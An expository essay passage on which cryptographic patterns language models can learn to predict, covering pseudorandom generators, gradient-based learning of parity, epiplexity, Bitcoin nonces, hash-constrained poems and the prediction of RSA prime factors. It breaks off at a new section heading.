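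In 1993, Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Kearns and Richard Lipton proved a matching result for learning functions from examples. They considered a generator whose seed selects a function f and some inputs x1, …, xm, and whose output is the inputs followed by their labels f(x1), …, f(xm). If every generator is breakable, some test distinguishes this output from random bits, and Yao's hybrid argument turns that test into a learner that predicts the next label from the earlier ones. The learner works when efficient processes draw both the function and the inputs at random. Its success rate is an average over both, so it may fail completely on rare functions.

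Nobody knows how to remove that condition in general. Valiant's original definition requires a learner to succeed on every function in a class and for every distribution of inputs, and it is not known whether being able to break all pseudorandom functions would give such a learner. For restricted classes, the implication can fail under standard assumptions. Karchmer discusses circuits that take a majority vote over weighted-threshold gates. These circuits are too weak to compute a pseudorandom function, yet no efficient algorithm can learn them in Valiant's sense if certain lattice problems are hard.

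Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, proved that a typical class of circuits either contains pseudorandom functions or has a learner, but never both. But the learner may choose its own inputs, use precomputed advice for each input length, and run for much longer than polynomial time, though still less than exponential.

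A language model's loss is an average over text, so the average-case results are the relevant ones. They imply that if one-way functions did not exist, some efficient algorithm, though not necessarily a neural network, could learn to predict hashed keys and generator output. Goldberg and colleagues also explain why the success of machine learning is not evidence that one-way functions don't exist. The theorems concern learners that would work for all small circuits, and nobody has shown that practical methods do this or that they break standard cryptography.

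### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

Language models learn by gradient descent, which can fail on targets that other efficient algorithms learn easily. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah analysed this process when the target is one of a large family of mutually uncorrelated functions.

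Let H be a family of functions h that assign +1 or −1 to each input, and suppose that any two of them are uncorrelated, so that they agree on exactly half of all inputs. A network with weights w outputs p(x) on input x. For each target h, let ∇L_h(w) be the gradient of the loss averaged over all inputs. Then the variance of this gradient across the family satisfies

Var_h[ ∇L_h(w) ] ≤ G(w)² / |H|,

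where |H| is the number of functions in the family and G(w)² is the average squared size of the gradient of the network's output. If H is huge, the gradient is almost the same whichever function is true.

The proof is short when the loss is half the squared error. The gradient is then the average of (p(x) − h(x)) · ∇p(x), which depends on the target h only through the average of h(x) · ∇p(x). For each weight, this is the correlation between h and the slope of the network's output with respect to that weight. The functions in H are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular unit vectors. By a generalisation of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of any slope with all the functions in H add up to at most the slope's squared length. Summed over the weights, they come to at most G(w)², so the average per function is at most G(w)²/|H|.

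Parity is the standard example. Each parity function selects some positions of the input and outputs whether the number of 1s at those positions is odd or even. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. For 100-bit inputs there are 2^100 such functions, so the gradient for a typical one differs from the family's average gradient by at most about G(w)/2^50, or 10^−15 times G(w). Estimating a gradient from B random examples gives an error of roughly G(w)/√B, so it would take about 2^100 examples to make the error as small as the difference. Even with that many examples, rounding would hide the difference, because 32-bit floating-point numbers are accurate to only about seven decimal digits.

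The obstacle is weaker for a smaller family of functions. If the family contains only parities of exactly three of the 100 positions, it has 161,700 functions, and the bound allows a typical difference of up to about G(w)/400. The bound then no longer rules out learning the function, though this doesn't prove that a network will learn it.

Other algorithms learn parity easily. Each example gives one linear equation over bits, in which each unknown indicates whether a position counts toward the parity. With 100 positions, slightly more than 100 random examples normally determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination finds them in about a million elementary steps. Servedio explains the difference through Kearns's model of statistical queries, in which a learner can't see individual examples and can only request averages over them, each with some error. Kearns proved that no efficient learner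 of this type can learn parity. A gradient averaged over a large batch is a statistic of this kind, whereas Gaussian elimination combines individual equations exactly.

Parity is therefore hard to learn only for some methods. Gaussian elimination learns it when every label is correct, but fails when some labels are randomly flipped, because combining the equations also combines their errors. Servedio reports that the best known algorithm for noisy parity takes time 2^(O(n/log n)) for n-bit inputs, and that researchers commonly believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

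The RSA example also hides a fixed selection of positions, but there the plaintext is a product modulo N instead of a sum modulo 2. A solver would need discrete logarithms modulo N to turn the products into sums, and no known efficient algorithm for ordinary computers can compute them. A secure pseudorandom function, by definition, resists every efficient method, including elimination.

Gradients are uninformative for pseudorandom functions too. Anyone who can query a function can estimate the gradient it would give a particular network. Different truly random functions give practically the same gradient, so if the gradient for a pseudorandom function F varied noticeably with the key, measuring it would distinguish F from a random function.

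The variance bound applies only to gradients averaged over all inputs, a limitation the cryptographic argument does not share. The gradient on a single example depends on that example's label, so it carries information about the target. In principle, a specially designed network could use this information to learn parity, but no efficient design could use it to learn a secure pseudorandom function.

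### A million bits with almost nothing to learn

Finzi and colleagues separate what a limited learner can extract from a text from what remains noise to it. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to texts, and sample from them, within a time limit T. Among these programs, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + average loss of P,

where |P| is the program's length in bits. If P* is the winner, its average loss is the text's time-bounded entropy, H_T, and its length |P*| is the text's epiplexity, S_T. A pattern enters the best program only if it pays for itself. For example, if describing a rule takes 1,000 bits, the rule must save more than 1,000 bits of loss over the whole text.

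For pseudorandom generators, the answer is their Theorem 9. If G stretches k random bits to n bits, and no polynomial-time test distinguishes its output from random bits with an advantage above ε(k), then for some constant c

n − 2 − n·ε(k) < H_Poly(G) ≤ n + c, and S_Poly(G) ≤ c + n·ε(k).

The subscript means the time limit is polynomial. In the earlier example of a million bits grown from a 128-bit seed, if ε is 2^−64, n·ε is far less than a trillionth of a bit, so the time-bounded entropy is at least about 999,998 bits. The epiplexity is at most c, essentially the length of a short program that guesses uniformly. The following table compares this text with coin tosses and with a simple pattern.

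| A million bits from | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | a small constant |
| A secure generator with a 128-bit seed | at most 128 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | a small constant |
| Alternating 0s and 1s, with the first bit random | 1 bit | a small constant | a small constant |

The lower bound on the entropy follows from a counting argument. A model saves *a* bits on an *n*-bit string if its loss on that string is *n* − *a*. Because a model's probabilities add up to 1, it can save *a* bits or more on at most a fraction 2^−*a* of all strings. Whether it does so on a given string can be checked efficiently, so it saves that much on the generator's output with probability at most 2^−*a* + ε(*k*). Adding these probabilities over all savings from 0 to *n* gives an average saving of less than 2 + *n*·ε(*k*)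 bits.

The bound on epiplexity then follows. Uniform guessing has a loss of exactly n bits and needs only a short program. Any better program could reduce the loss by only about two bits, so it could be at most about two bits longer than the uniform-guessing program.

The theorem assumes that every text has a fresh random seed. If a text comes from one fixed seed, a program containing the generator and that seed can reproduce it exactly. By definition, the million bits would then have almost no time-bounded entropy and an epiplexity of perhaps a few thousand bits. Similarly, if the key is fixed, the best program for the list of pairs x and F(k, x) contains the key. No learner could find either program efficiently, but epiplexity depends on which short programs exist, while training pressure depends on which ones a learner can reach. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could restrict the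 definition to models that a given training procedure can reach, which would bring epiplexity closer to training pressure.

The simplest way to estimate epiplexity from a real training run is to measure the area between the loss curve and its final level. A text that takes a long time to learn gives a large area. By this measure, a model has little to learn from coin tosses or the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, since it soon reaches uniform guessing and its loss then stays flat.

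### The pressure that remains

A model can learn the format of random strings. An untrained predictor that reads text one byte at a time and gives each of the 256 possible values the same probability has a loss of 8 bits per character, or 256 bits on a 32-character hexadecimal key. Once it has learnt that only sixteen characters can occur in such a key, its loss falls to 128 bits. It can also learn which labels come before a key and how long keys usually are, so that it can start and stop guessing uniformly at the right points. Training rewards these skills because they reduce the loss and a model can acquire them gradually.

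After that, training's adjustments to the model's predictions average to zero over many keys. When a digit appears, training raises its score in proportion to 15/16, which is one minus the probability the model gave it, and lowers the score of each of the other fifteen digits in proportion to 1/16. These adjustments cancel because each digit appears one time in sixteen, and no feature of the preceding text that the model can compute makes one digit more likely than another.

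The critics are therefore right that such tokens add a constant to the loss on average, but in individual training steps each key also moves the weights slightly in a random direction, which adds noise to what the model learns from other text. The model may also memorise a key that appears repeatedly.

The 128-bit level is a loss floor, the loss that remains however long a given kind of model trains. A model at this floor makes the best forecast available to it, but if asked to continue a text that ends in a hash, it will print a well-formed key that is almost certainly wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) gives a similar example, "What is the decryption of c?", which is intractable to answer, although "I don't know" is a valid reply. The hash list can't teach that reply because every entry ends with the correct plaintext.

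### Fixed sizes and weaker generators

The theorems are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the seed grows. A real generator has a seed of fixed length, say 128 bits, and trying all 2^128 seeds takes a fixed number of steps, so Theorem 9 implies nothing about any single generator. But the counting argument behind it also works at fixed sizes. If no test within some computing budget gains an advantage above ε, then no model with a slightly smaller budget can save more than 2 + n·ε bits on average.

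The n·ε term corresponds to guessing seeds, which gains as little here as guessing keys does on the hash list. A predictor that tried 2^80 of the 2^128 seeds would save about four billionths of a bit on average. Even if every arithmetic operation in a training run of 10^27 (about 2^90) operations could test a whole seed, the run would cover only about 1/2^38 of the possible seeds for a single text.

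The other assumption is that the generator is secure, but some are not. If a program takes its seed from the clock, in whole seconds within a known year, it has only about 31.5 million possible seeds. A predictor with access to the program could try them all, and its total loss over the entire output would be about 25 bits. Many ordinary number generators are insecure even with long random seeds, and networks partly learn some of them.

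A text can also be unpredictable to a language model without being cryptographically secure. Polynomial time allows a lot of computation, whereas a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) runs only a fixed number of layers before each token. Finzi and colleagues point out that cryptographers have built functions that resist attackers with much tighter limits, such as quadratic time or circuits of limited depth. They suggest that these finer distinctions may matter for transformers, including whether a model answers in a single pass or works through intermediate steps. A model limited to one pass could therefore have a loss floor well above the time-bounded entropy that Theorem 9 describes.

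## Bitcoin nonces: predicting the result of a search from its goal

The answers in a hash list are chosen before they are hashed, whereas a machine finds a Bitcoin nonce by trial and error. The condition that a nonce has to meet is public, so a predictor with access to Bitcoin's records can use the exact goal of the search as input.

Bitcoin stores its payments in a chain of blocks, and machines called miners compete to add the next block in return for new coins and fees. A miner repeatedly changes the block's 80-byte header and hashes it twice with SHA-256. It wins if the result, read as a 256-bit number, is no higher than a public threshold called the target. A miner is therefore an optimizer with a known goal but no known method better than guessing. Bitcoin Wiki's *Block hashing algorithm* states that every hash has the same chance of winning.

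### One block

Cook's *How blocks are chained in a blockchain* gives the raw header of block 920,993. The header's six fields are decoded below, in the order listed in the developer guide *Block Chain*.

| Field | Bytes | Value in block 920,993 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4 | 3fffe000 |
| Hash of the previous header | 32 | nineteen zeros, then 15e25e1a… |
| Merkle root | 32 | 830f0f20… |
| Time | 4 | 27 October 2025, 07:42:40 UTC |
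| Encoded target | 4 | 1701eb21 |
| Nonce | 4 | b6fbf296, or 3,069,964,950 in decimal |

The Merkle root is a hash that depends on every transaction in the block. The nonce has no meaning, and miners change it only to get a new hash. The encoded target works like scientific notation. Its first byte, 17 in hexadecimal or 23 in decimal, gives the size of the number, and the other three bytes give its leading digits. Written out in 64 hexadecimal digits, this target begins with nineteen zeros and then 1eb21. The header's hash begins with twenty zeros and then 8c70. The hash is about 29% of the target, so the block is valid.

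A miner typically starts the nonce at 0 and counts up. After trying all 2^32 values, it must change another part of the header, such as the time, some spare bits in the version field, or the Merkle root, which changes when the miner alters a number inside the block's first transaction. That transaction also pays the miner's own address, so different miners practically never try the same header.

Bitcoin expresses the size of the search as a difficulty. Cook (2026), in *bitcoin mining difficulty*, explains that the original task had a difficulty of 1 and took about 2^32 attempts, and that the expected number of attempts grows in proportion to the difficulty. The network adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports a difficulty of 145.09 trillion from 27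 November 2026. Multiplying by 2^32 gives 6.2 × 10^23 expected attempts per block, or about 2^79. The whole network makes about 10^21 attempts a second, so a block takes about ten minutes.

### What knowing the goal is worth

Suppose a text will contain one of N candidates, and a predictor that isn't given the goal assigns them equal probability. Its loss is log2 N bits. If a fraction 2^−k of the candidates meets the goal, a predictor given the goal and unlimited computation can test them all and discard the failures. That leaves N · 2^−k candidates and a loss of log2 N − k, so being given the goal reduces the loss by k bits. The reduction is almost zero for a predictor that is given the goal but cannot test candidates, because it cannot identify which ones to discard.

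When the text already gives the other five header fields, only the 2^32 possible nonces remain, and almost always just one of them meets the goal. The goal then supplies all 32 bits of information needed to predict the nonce, which a search can find in at most 4.29 billion trials.

If the predictor must also guess the miner's other free choices, about one header in 2^79 meets the goal, so k is 79. Helmy (2020), in *Coin Metrics' State of the Network*, mentions that a header often has no winning nonce. A win takes the difficulty times 2^32 attempts on average, and a header has only 2^32 possible nonces, so the share of headers with a winning nonce is about one divided by the difficulty, currently one in 145 trillion. Knowing that a printed header has a winning nonce therefore gives 47 bits of information about the fields before the nonce, and the remaining 32 bits are about the nonce itself.

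Nobody could collect the first 47 bits in practice. A search of 2^79 attempts would find a valid header, but almost certainly not the one in the text, because the miner who produced that one would have chosen different transactions and a different address. The predictor would also have to know the order the miner tried its headers in, or test every header the miner might have used.

### The price of a bit

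In the easier case, where only the nonce is missing, a predictor with a million trials finds it with probability 0.00023. Finding it saves 32 bits, so the average saving is 0.0075 bits. When the predictor fails, it can still rule out a million values, which adds about 0.0003 bits. Saving one bit therefore takes around 130 million trials. The first bit is no easier to save, because a failed trial rules out only the value tried.

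Predicting the nonce takes this much search before any of it has appeared. A language model usually reads a long number in pieces, and each piece narrows the remaining search.

| Hexadecimal digits of the nonce still to come | Trials that settle them | Bits saved | Trials per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4,294,967,296 | 32 | 134 million |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 52,000 |
| 2 | 256 | 8 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

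So a predictor that can run about a million trials should guess the first three digits, for a loss of 12 bits, and start searching only after it has seen them. It can then find the other five by elimination. Similarly, if a 128-bit key is printed after its hash, a predictor that could test 2^60 keys would have to guess the first 17 characters but could then find the last 15. This method doesn't work for a nonce if the page prints it before the rest of the header, because the predictor then doesn't have a complete header to hash.

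### What a predictor gets without searching

The goal also helps predict the hash, without any hashing. A predictor that knows the target can be sure that the hash of any block in the same two-week period as block 920,993 begins with nineteen hexadecimal zeros. The twentieth digit must be 0 or 1, with nearly equal chances. This lowers the loss on the hash by about 79 bits, from 256 to 177. A model can learn this pattern from examples because every block's hash begins with zeros.

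Other parts of the header are also easy to predict. The hash of the previous header can be copied if the previous block is on the page, and the encoded target stays the same for 2,016 blocks. If blocks arrive at random with an average gap of ten minutes, the 32-bit time field has only about 11 bits of entropy. Differences between miners' clocks make the times slightly less regular. For example, block 920,994 is timestamped 27 seconds earlier than the block before it. Bitcoin allows this because a block's time only has to be later than the median of the previous eleven.

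Even the nonce isn't perfectly uniform. In 2013 Sergio Demian Lerner counted the last bytes of the nonces in the first 36,288 blocks. According to Bitcoin Archive's *Sergio Demian Lerner discovers a second fingerprint in Satoshi's mining* (2013), each value from 0 to 9 occurred 247 to 324 times, and each value from 10 to 18 occurred 2 to 6 times. In a uniform distribution, each value would occur about 142 times. The likely source of the pattern is one early miner, widely assumed to be Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor Satoshi Nakamoto, whose software scanned only some of the nonces. A predictor that has learned this distribution saves about one bit whenever the last byte is one of the common values.

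A different pattern appeared around 2016. In early 2019 BitMEX's *The Mystery Of The Bitcoin Nonce Pattern* charted four bands in which nonces were unusually rare. The bands were clearest in blocks from Antpool, a group of miners that share their rewards. BitMEX suspected a quirk in mining hardware or in an optimization called AsicBoost, but reached no firm explanation. Helmy argued against AsicBoost as the cause, because the bands remained visible between August 2017, when its covert form became practically unusable, and October 2018, when the first firmware for its overt form came out. The bands did match the periods when the Antminer S7 and S9 families of mining machines dominated the network, and they had faded by April 2020 as newer machines took over. This evidence is only a match in timing, though a fairly detailed one, since the bands also narrowed when the S9 replaced the S7.

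Suppose miners avoided a tenth of the range. Knowing this would save 0.15 bits per nonce, as much as 20 million trials would. A model would need only a rough table of which ranges were rare in which years, and it could get the year from the time field, which comes shortly before the nonce. Training can teach such a table gradually, because even a crude version lowers the loss.

As Helmy points out, however, a nonce in the ranges miners neglect is as likely to work as any other, so the bands are useless for mining. A predictor can therefore get better at guessing nonces without learning anything about how to find one.

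### One pass, written reasoning and code

Testing each new nonce takes about 128 sequential steps of SHA-256. The padded header fills two 64-byte blocks. The nonce is in the second, so a miner needs to process the first only once. Processing the second block takes 64 steps, and hashing the result takes another 64. The largest version of GPT-3 had 96 layers, so it would have had to compute more than one step per layer to test a single nonce before the next token.

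The amount of arithmetic is less of a problem. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token performs about 200 billion operations, enough for tens of millions of trials on an ordinary processor. But a processor runs the same few instructions in a loop, and a transformer cannot loop within a pass, so it would need a separate circuit for every nonce it tested at once. If each circuit took a million weights, which is a rough guess, the model could hold 100,000 of them. That would be enough to determine the last four digits of a nonce, but only if the model had enough layers and did nothing else.

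A model that writes out its reasoning can run a loop. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reason before predicting the next token, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. On the hardest tokens in a set of competition mathematics problems and solutions, the trained model's accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting without reasoning. When the original model reasoned first, its accuracy was only 1.4%.

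Dong and colleagues skipped tokens that a small model could predict with confidence, so that training would concentrate on difficult ones. That filter would keep the nonces on a page of Bitcoin blocks. A small model's uncertainty doesn't show whether a token is hard but worth thinking about or infeasible to predict.

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward closer to the loss in bits. The model writes a thought, and its reward is the log-probability of the next token given the thought, minus the log-probability that a slightly older copy of the model gives that token without a thought. The reward therefore equals the reduction in loss relative to that copy. With thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.17% on mathematics and science benchmarks. Doubling the limit raised the average only to 42.21%. Training on 170 million tokens in this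 way took as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion.

Such a thought has room to test about one nonce. Each SHA-256 step produces two new 32-bit values and uses a third, so writing out just these values for the 128 steps takes around 3,000 hexadecimal characters. If the model made no mistakes, testing one nonce before any digit of the correct one had appeared would gain it less than a hundred-millionth of a bit on average, while testing one candidate for the final digit would gain it a third of a bit. Writing out all 2^32 trials would take about 13 trillion characters, while the entire training of a 12-billion-parameter model used by Hatamizadeh and colleagues took 20 trillion tokens. The blog post *Mining Bitcoin with pencil and paper* (2014) estimates that a person could compute 0.67 hashes a day by hand. At that rate, 2^32 trials would take over 17 million years.

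Written steps help much more when the computation is long but fixed. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers trained to predict the parity of 50 bits. Their accuracy stayed near 50% during next-token training, but it rose immediately once reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers, and their responses became longer. The training data already contained a few worked solutions, and reinforcement learning made the models produce such solutions more often. Parity takes about 50 simple steps, so one correct demonstration shows a model every step. A demonstration of one nonce trial teaches a model how to run a trial, but the model would still need to run billions of trials to find a valid nonce.

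A model that can run code can easily find the missing nonce, since a desktop processor testing 50 million nonces a second goes through all 2^32 in under a minute and a half. The loss floor on a nonce after its header is therefore about 32 bits for a model that cannot test candidates and almost zero for one that can run a short program. Specialised machines making 10^15 attempts a second could recover the nonces of all 977,760 blocks mined before the November reset in about four seconds. Nearly all of the original miners' work went into finding headers that had a winning nonce at all. Code doesn't help with that part, and the same desktop processor would need about 400 million years to find one valid new header at the current difficulty.

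### Poems with eights in their hashes

The writer Robin Sloan invented the amulet, a kind of poem that also results from a search with a public goal. It must be at most 64 bytes long, and its SHA-256 hash in hexadecimal must contain at least four eights in a row. About one text in 1,100 meets the hash requirement by chance, so knowing that a text meets it provides about 10 bits of information about the text.

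*Making Amulets with Llama 2* describes a search for much longer runs. Its programmer had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, write short lines stating that their hash had twelve eights. A program then varied each line's capitals and punctuation and added one of 15 endings and one of 22 emoticons. A line with eight words and two commas gave 554,273,280 versions. The program hashed about 50 million versions a second, and after around 24 hours it found a poem whose hash contains twelve eights in a row.

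That fits the odds. About one hash in 5.7 trillion has such a run, so the goal is worth 42 bits and the expected search takes about 31 hours. At those odds, only about one line in 10,000 has a winning version, just as most Bitcoin headers have no winning nonce. Llama 2 could easily imitate the claim, but the claim was almost never true of what it wrote, and making it true was left entirely to the hashing program.

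A predictor that knows the rule can use it with little computation in two places. First, if the hash follows the poem, the run of eights saves the same 42 bits. Its twelve digits are worth 48 bits, but the predictor loses about 6 because it doesn't know where the run starts. Second, once the predictor has read everything up to the closing punctuation, only 330 combinations of ending and emoticon remain. Hashing all of them identifies the right one and saves 8.4 bits, at about 40 hashes per bit. Predicting the earlier choices of capitals and commas takes far more computation, because each leaves many more possible versions to test.

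### Whether training could pay for a search

As far as anyone knows, predicting the first digits of a nonce much better than their frequencies allow requires a search of billions of trials. For the last digit, sixteen trials are enough. A compact program for SHA-256 might take 10,000 bits. If a text printed the complete header of every block so far, using the program to settle only the last digit of each nonce would save about 3.9 million bits, hundreds of times the program's length. Judged by the savings alone, the program would be worth including under the standard that Finzi and colleagues use for epiplexity.

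Gradient descent is unlikely to find such a program, though. A circuit that gets 127 of the 128 steps right produces a hash unrelated to the correct one, so it identifies no nonces. The network must also compare the result with the target and use the comparison to make its prediction. Until all of this works, improving any one part barely lowers the loss. Some networks trained on weaker number generators do seem to enumerate candidates, but testing each candidate is far simpler than computing a double SHA-256.

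A model can more easily improve at predicting ordinary text about the same blocks. The web page *Bitcoin Block 925,124* (2025) reports a total of 185.48 bitcoin sent and an average transaction of 0.0388 before it gives the number of transactions, 4,777. Dividing the total by the average narrows that number to twelve possibilities. Even an approximate division rules out most of the alternatives, so a model can learn the division gradually.

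The possible gain from predicting nonces is also small. Perfect prediction of every nonce in Bitcoin's history would save about 31 million bits, or three millionths of a bit per token over a training set of ten trillion tokens, so Kulveit's resource-limited predictor would use its capacity for other text. Training with access to code avoids most of these obstacles, since the model could call an existing SHA-256 routine in a loop of a few lines instead of building the hash into its weights.

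## Prime factors after their product: why the order of the text matters

A text can print a product before its two prime factors, as in the list Yudkowsky imagined, or after them. The facts are the same either way, but a predictor has to factor the product only if the product comes first.

### A 2,048-bit product

Many RSA keys contain the product of two random 1,024-bit primes. Key generators usually draw the primes from the upper part of the 1,024-bit range, so that the product always has 2,048 bits. About one number in 710 of this size is prime, so there are about 2^1013 primes to choose from, and each prime has an entropy of about 1,013 bits. If the text always lists the smaller prime first, the pair has an entropy of about 2,025 bits, one less than twice 1,013, because the text doesn't show which prime the generator drew first.

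When the primes come first, a predictor can achieve a loss close to 2,025 bits with little computation. It guesses most digits uniformly, tests which endings would make each number prime, and then multiplies the primes to predict the product with no further loss. When the product comes first, a predictor with unlimited computation has a loss of 2,025 bits on the product and none on the primes.

A realistic predictor can't match that total when the product comes first, but its loss on the primes depends heavily on which computations it can do.

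| What the predictor can do | Loss on the first prime | Loss on the second prime |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the format | 1,024 bits | 1,024 bits |
| Also test for primes in the right range | about 1,013 bits | about 1,013 bits |
| Also divide | about 1,013 bits | 0 |
| Also use Coppersmith's method | about 510 bits | 0 |
| Factor the product | 0 | 0 |

Division lowers the loss more than any other feasible skill, and a model can learn it gradually. If the product ends in 3 and the first prime ends in 7, the second prime must end in 9, since 7 × 9 = 63 and no other last digit works. Roughly dividing the leading digits gives the first digits of the second prime. Each partial skill lowers the loss on some digits, so training rewards it long before the model can divide exactly.

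### Half a prime is enough

Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 how to factor such a product efficiently once the leading half of one prime is known. A 1985 method by Ron Rivest and Adi Shamir needed about two thirds of the prime. A predictor that reads the first prime from left to right can therefore compute its last 512 bits after seeing the first 512.

Let N = pq, and let a be the known half of p followed by 512 zero bits. Then p = a + x, where the unknown x is less than 2^512. Both N and a + x are multiples of p, so N², N(a + x) and (a + x)² are multiples of p². Similarly, we can build many polynomials in x whose values at the correct x are multiples of p^m, for some fixed m. Adding or subtracting whole-number multiples of these polynomials gives others with the same property.

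A procedure called lattice reduction then finds a combination with coefficients so small that its absolute value stays below p^m for every x under 2^512. At the correct x, this value is also a multiple of p^m, so it must be zero. The correct x is therefore a root of an ordinary polynomial, and standard methods find it quickly. In practice, knowing a few bits more than half makes the computation much faster.

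With fewer leading bits, the only known way to use the method is to guess the missing ones. The predictor therefore has a loss of about one bit on each of the first 512 bits, except for two or three that it can infer from the size of the product. Its loss on the product is also about 2,042 bits, when 2,025 would be possible in principle. It can rule out numbers with small factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to tell a product of two large primes from other large composites that have no small factors. The total loss per entry is about 2,550 bits with the product first and 2,025 with the primes first.

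Gradient descent is no more likely to find Coppersmith's method than it is to find a program for SHA-256. But a model that can run code could call an existing implementation of the method, which would lower its loss floor by about 500 bits per entry.

### Keys that share a prime

Some real keys are much easier to factor. In 2012 Nadia Heninger, Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and J. Alex Halderman collected public keys from across the internet and searched for products that shared a prime. Euclid's algorithm finds the shared prime without factoring either product. Applied to 9,797 and 8,633, it gives the remainders 1,164, 485, 194 and 97. Since 97 divides 194 exactly, it is the greatest common divisor, and the two products are 97 × 101 and 89 × 97.

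The team obtained the private keys of 0.50% of hosts using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and 0.03% of hosts using SSH, a protocol for remote logins. Most of the weak keys came from devices such as routers and firewalls, which had generated them before gathering enough randomness. Two devices could start in the same state and generate the same first prime, but their states could diverge before they generated the second.

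A predictor reading a long list of keys could check whether each new product shares a prime with an earlier one. If one entry in 200 did, this would save about 2.5 bits per entry on average, beyond what Coppersmith's method saves. The saving depends on a flaw in how the writers chose their primes, so a list from a sound generator would not provide it.

### Factoring records and quantum computers

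As with hash functions, the evidence that factoring is hard is the record of attacks on it. In February 2020 a team that included Heninger factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, using about 2,700 core-years of computing. It used the number field sieve, the fastest known method for such numbers on ordinary computers. By the usual formula for the method's running time, factoring a 2,048-bit product would take roughly 200 billion times as much work. The US standards agency NIST rates 2,048-bit RSA keys at 112 bits of security, meaning that breaking one would take about 2^112 operations.

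A large quantum computer could factor the product, N, efficiently with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. The algorithm picks a number and finds the period with which its powers repeat modulo N, which is the only step that needs a quantum computer. For N = 55 and the number 12, the powers are 12, 34, 23 and 1, so the period is 4. The second power, 34, is halfway through the cycle, and its square is 1 modulo 55. Therefore 34² − 1, or 33 × 35, is a multiple of 55. The greatest common divisors of 33 and 35 with 55 are 11 and 5, the two prime factors.

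In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit product would take 20 million noisy qubits (error-prone quantum bits) and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million noisy qubits running for less than a week. The largest general-purpose quantum processors at the time had around a thousand qubits. A predictor with access to a machine like the one Gidney describes could factor the printed product and predict both primes with no loss, so the 510 infeasible bits would become feasible to predict, though only with a large amount of computation.

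A quantum computer would help much less with inverting hashes than with factoring, because hashes have no known repeating structure that Shor's algorithm could use. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, searches 2^k candidates with about 2^(k/2) evaluations, most of which have to run one after another. Finding a 128-bit key from its hash would take about 2^64 evaluations. If each evaluation of SHA-256 took one second, which is a rough guess, a quantum computer could find the last 39 bits of a key in a week, given the rest. An ordinary processor testing 50 million keys a second would take about three hours.

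### How large a gap one-wayness guarantees

Finzi and colleagues prove that order matters in general, provided that one-way permutations exist. Their Theorem 13 takes a random n-bit string X and its image Y = f(X), where f is a one-way permutation. Then

H_Poly(Y) + H_Poly(X | Y) > H_Poly(X) + H_Poly(Y | X) + ω(log n).

The left side is the time-bounded entropy when the output comes first in the text, and the right side is the same quantity when the input comes first. The term ω(log n) grows faster than any constant multiple of log n.

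X and Y are both uniformly random, so the loss on whichever comes first is about n bits. The loss on Y given X is almost zero, so the difference between the two orders comes from predicting X from Y. A model with a low loss on that prediction could invert f by sampling from its predictions. Because f is one-way, the loss must grow faster than any constant multiple of log n.

The definition can't guarantee much more than that, because a one-way function can copy part of its input into its output. If f copies all but the last √n bits of its input and applies a one-way permutation to the rest, a predictor that sees the output can keep its loss on the input to at most √n bits, or 32 bits for n = 1,024.

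Even a concrete estimate of the computation needed for factoring guarantees only part of the believed gap. Suppose factoring a 2,048-bit product takes at least 2^112 operations, and a predictor uses 2^50 operations to forecast the first prime. If its average loss were below 62 bits, the same sampling would yield a correct factor an average of more than once in 2^62 attempts, so factoring would take fewer than 2^112 operations on average, contradicting the assumption. By this rough calculation, the assumption guarantees a loss of about 62 bits. The other 450 or so bits of the gap are believed only because nobody knows how to extract some of a prime's leading bits with less computation than factoring the whole product takes.

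Finzi and colleagues also show that if a model predicts in both orders and fits the easy one well, its probabilities must violate Bayes' theorem on at least one input, by a factor that grows faster than any power of n. In the factoring example, a feasible predictor would give the same three numbers a probability of about 2^−2025 with the primes first and about 2^−2550 with the product first.

### Running Rule 30 backwards

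Finzi and colleagues looked for such a gap in practice with Rule 30, a cellular automaton that updates a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. Each cell takes the old value of its left neighbour, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour contained a 1. On a ring of five cells, 00100 becomes 01110. They ran the rule for eight steps on rings of various sizes and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first, or the first from the last.

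The loss reached the Shannon entropy in the forward direction but stayed above it in reverse as the rings grew. The team also wrote one forward step in RASP-L, a restricted programming language for expressing computations that transformers can perform. This showed that a transformer could compute the forward direction.

Eight steps on a ring are easy to undo, although Finzi and colleagues call this a conjectured one-way function. An algorithm can start with the final row and guess the previous values of two neighbouring cells. The rule then determines the previous value of the cell to their left, then the next one, and so on around the ring. There are four possible guesses, so each row has at most four predecessors, and going back eight steps gives at most 4^8, or 65,536, candidates. A short program could list them all quickly. The reverse gap in this experiment is therefore a loss floor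 for the trained networks that is well above what an efficient algorithm could achieve, and it is little evidence about cryptographic hardness.

### Writing a whole string and writing it token by token

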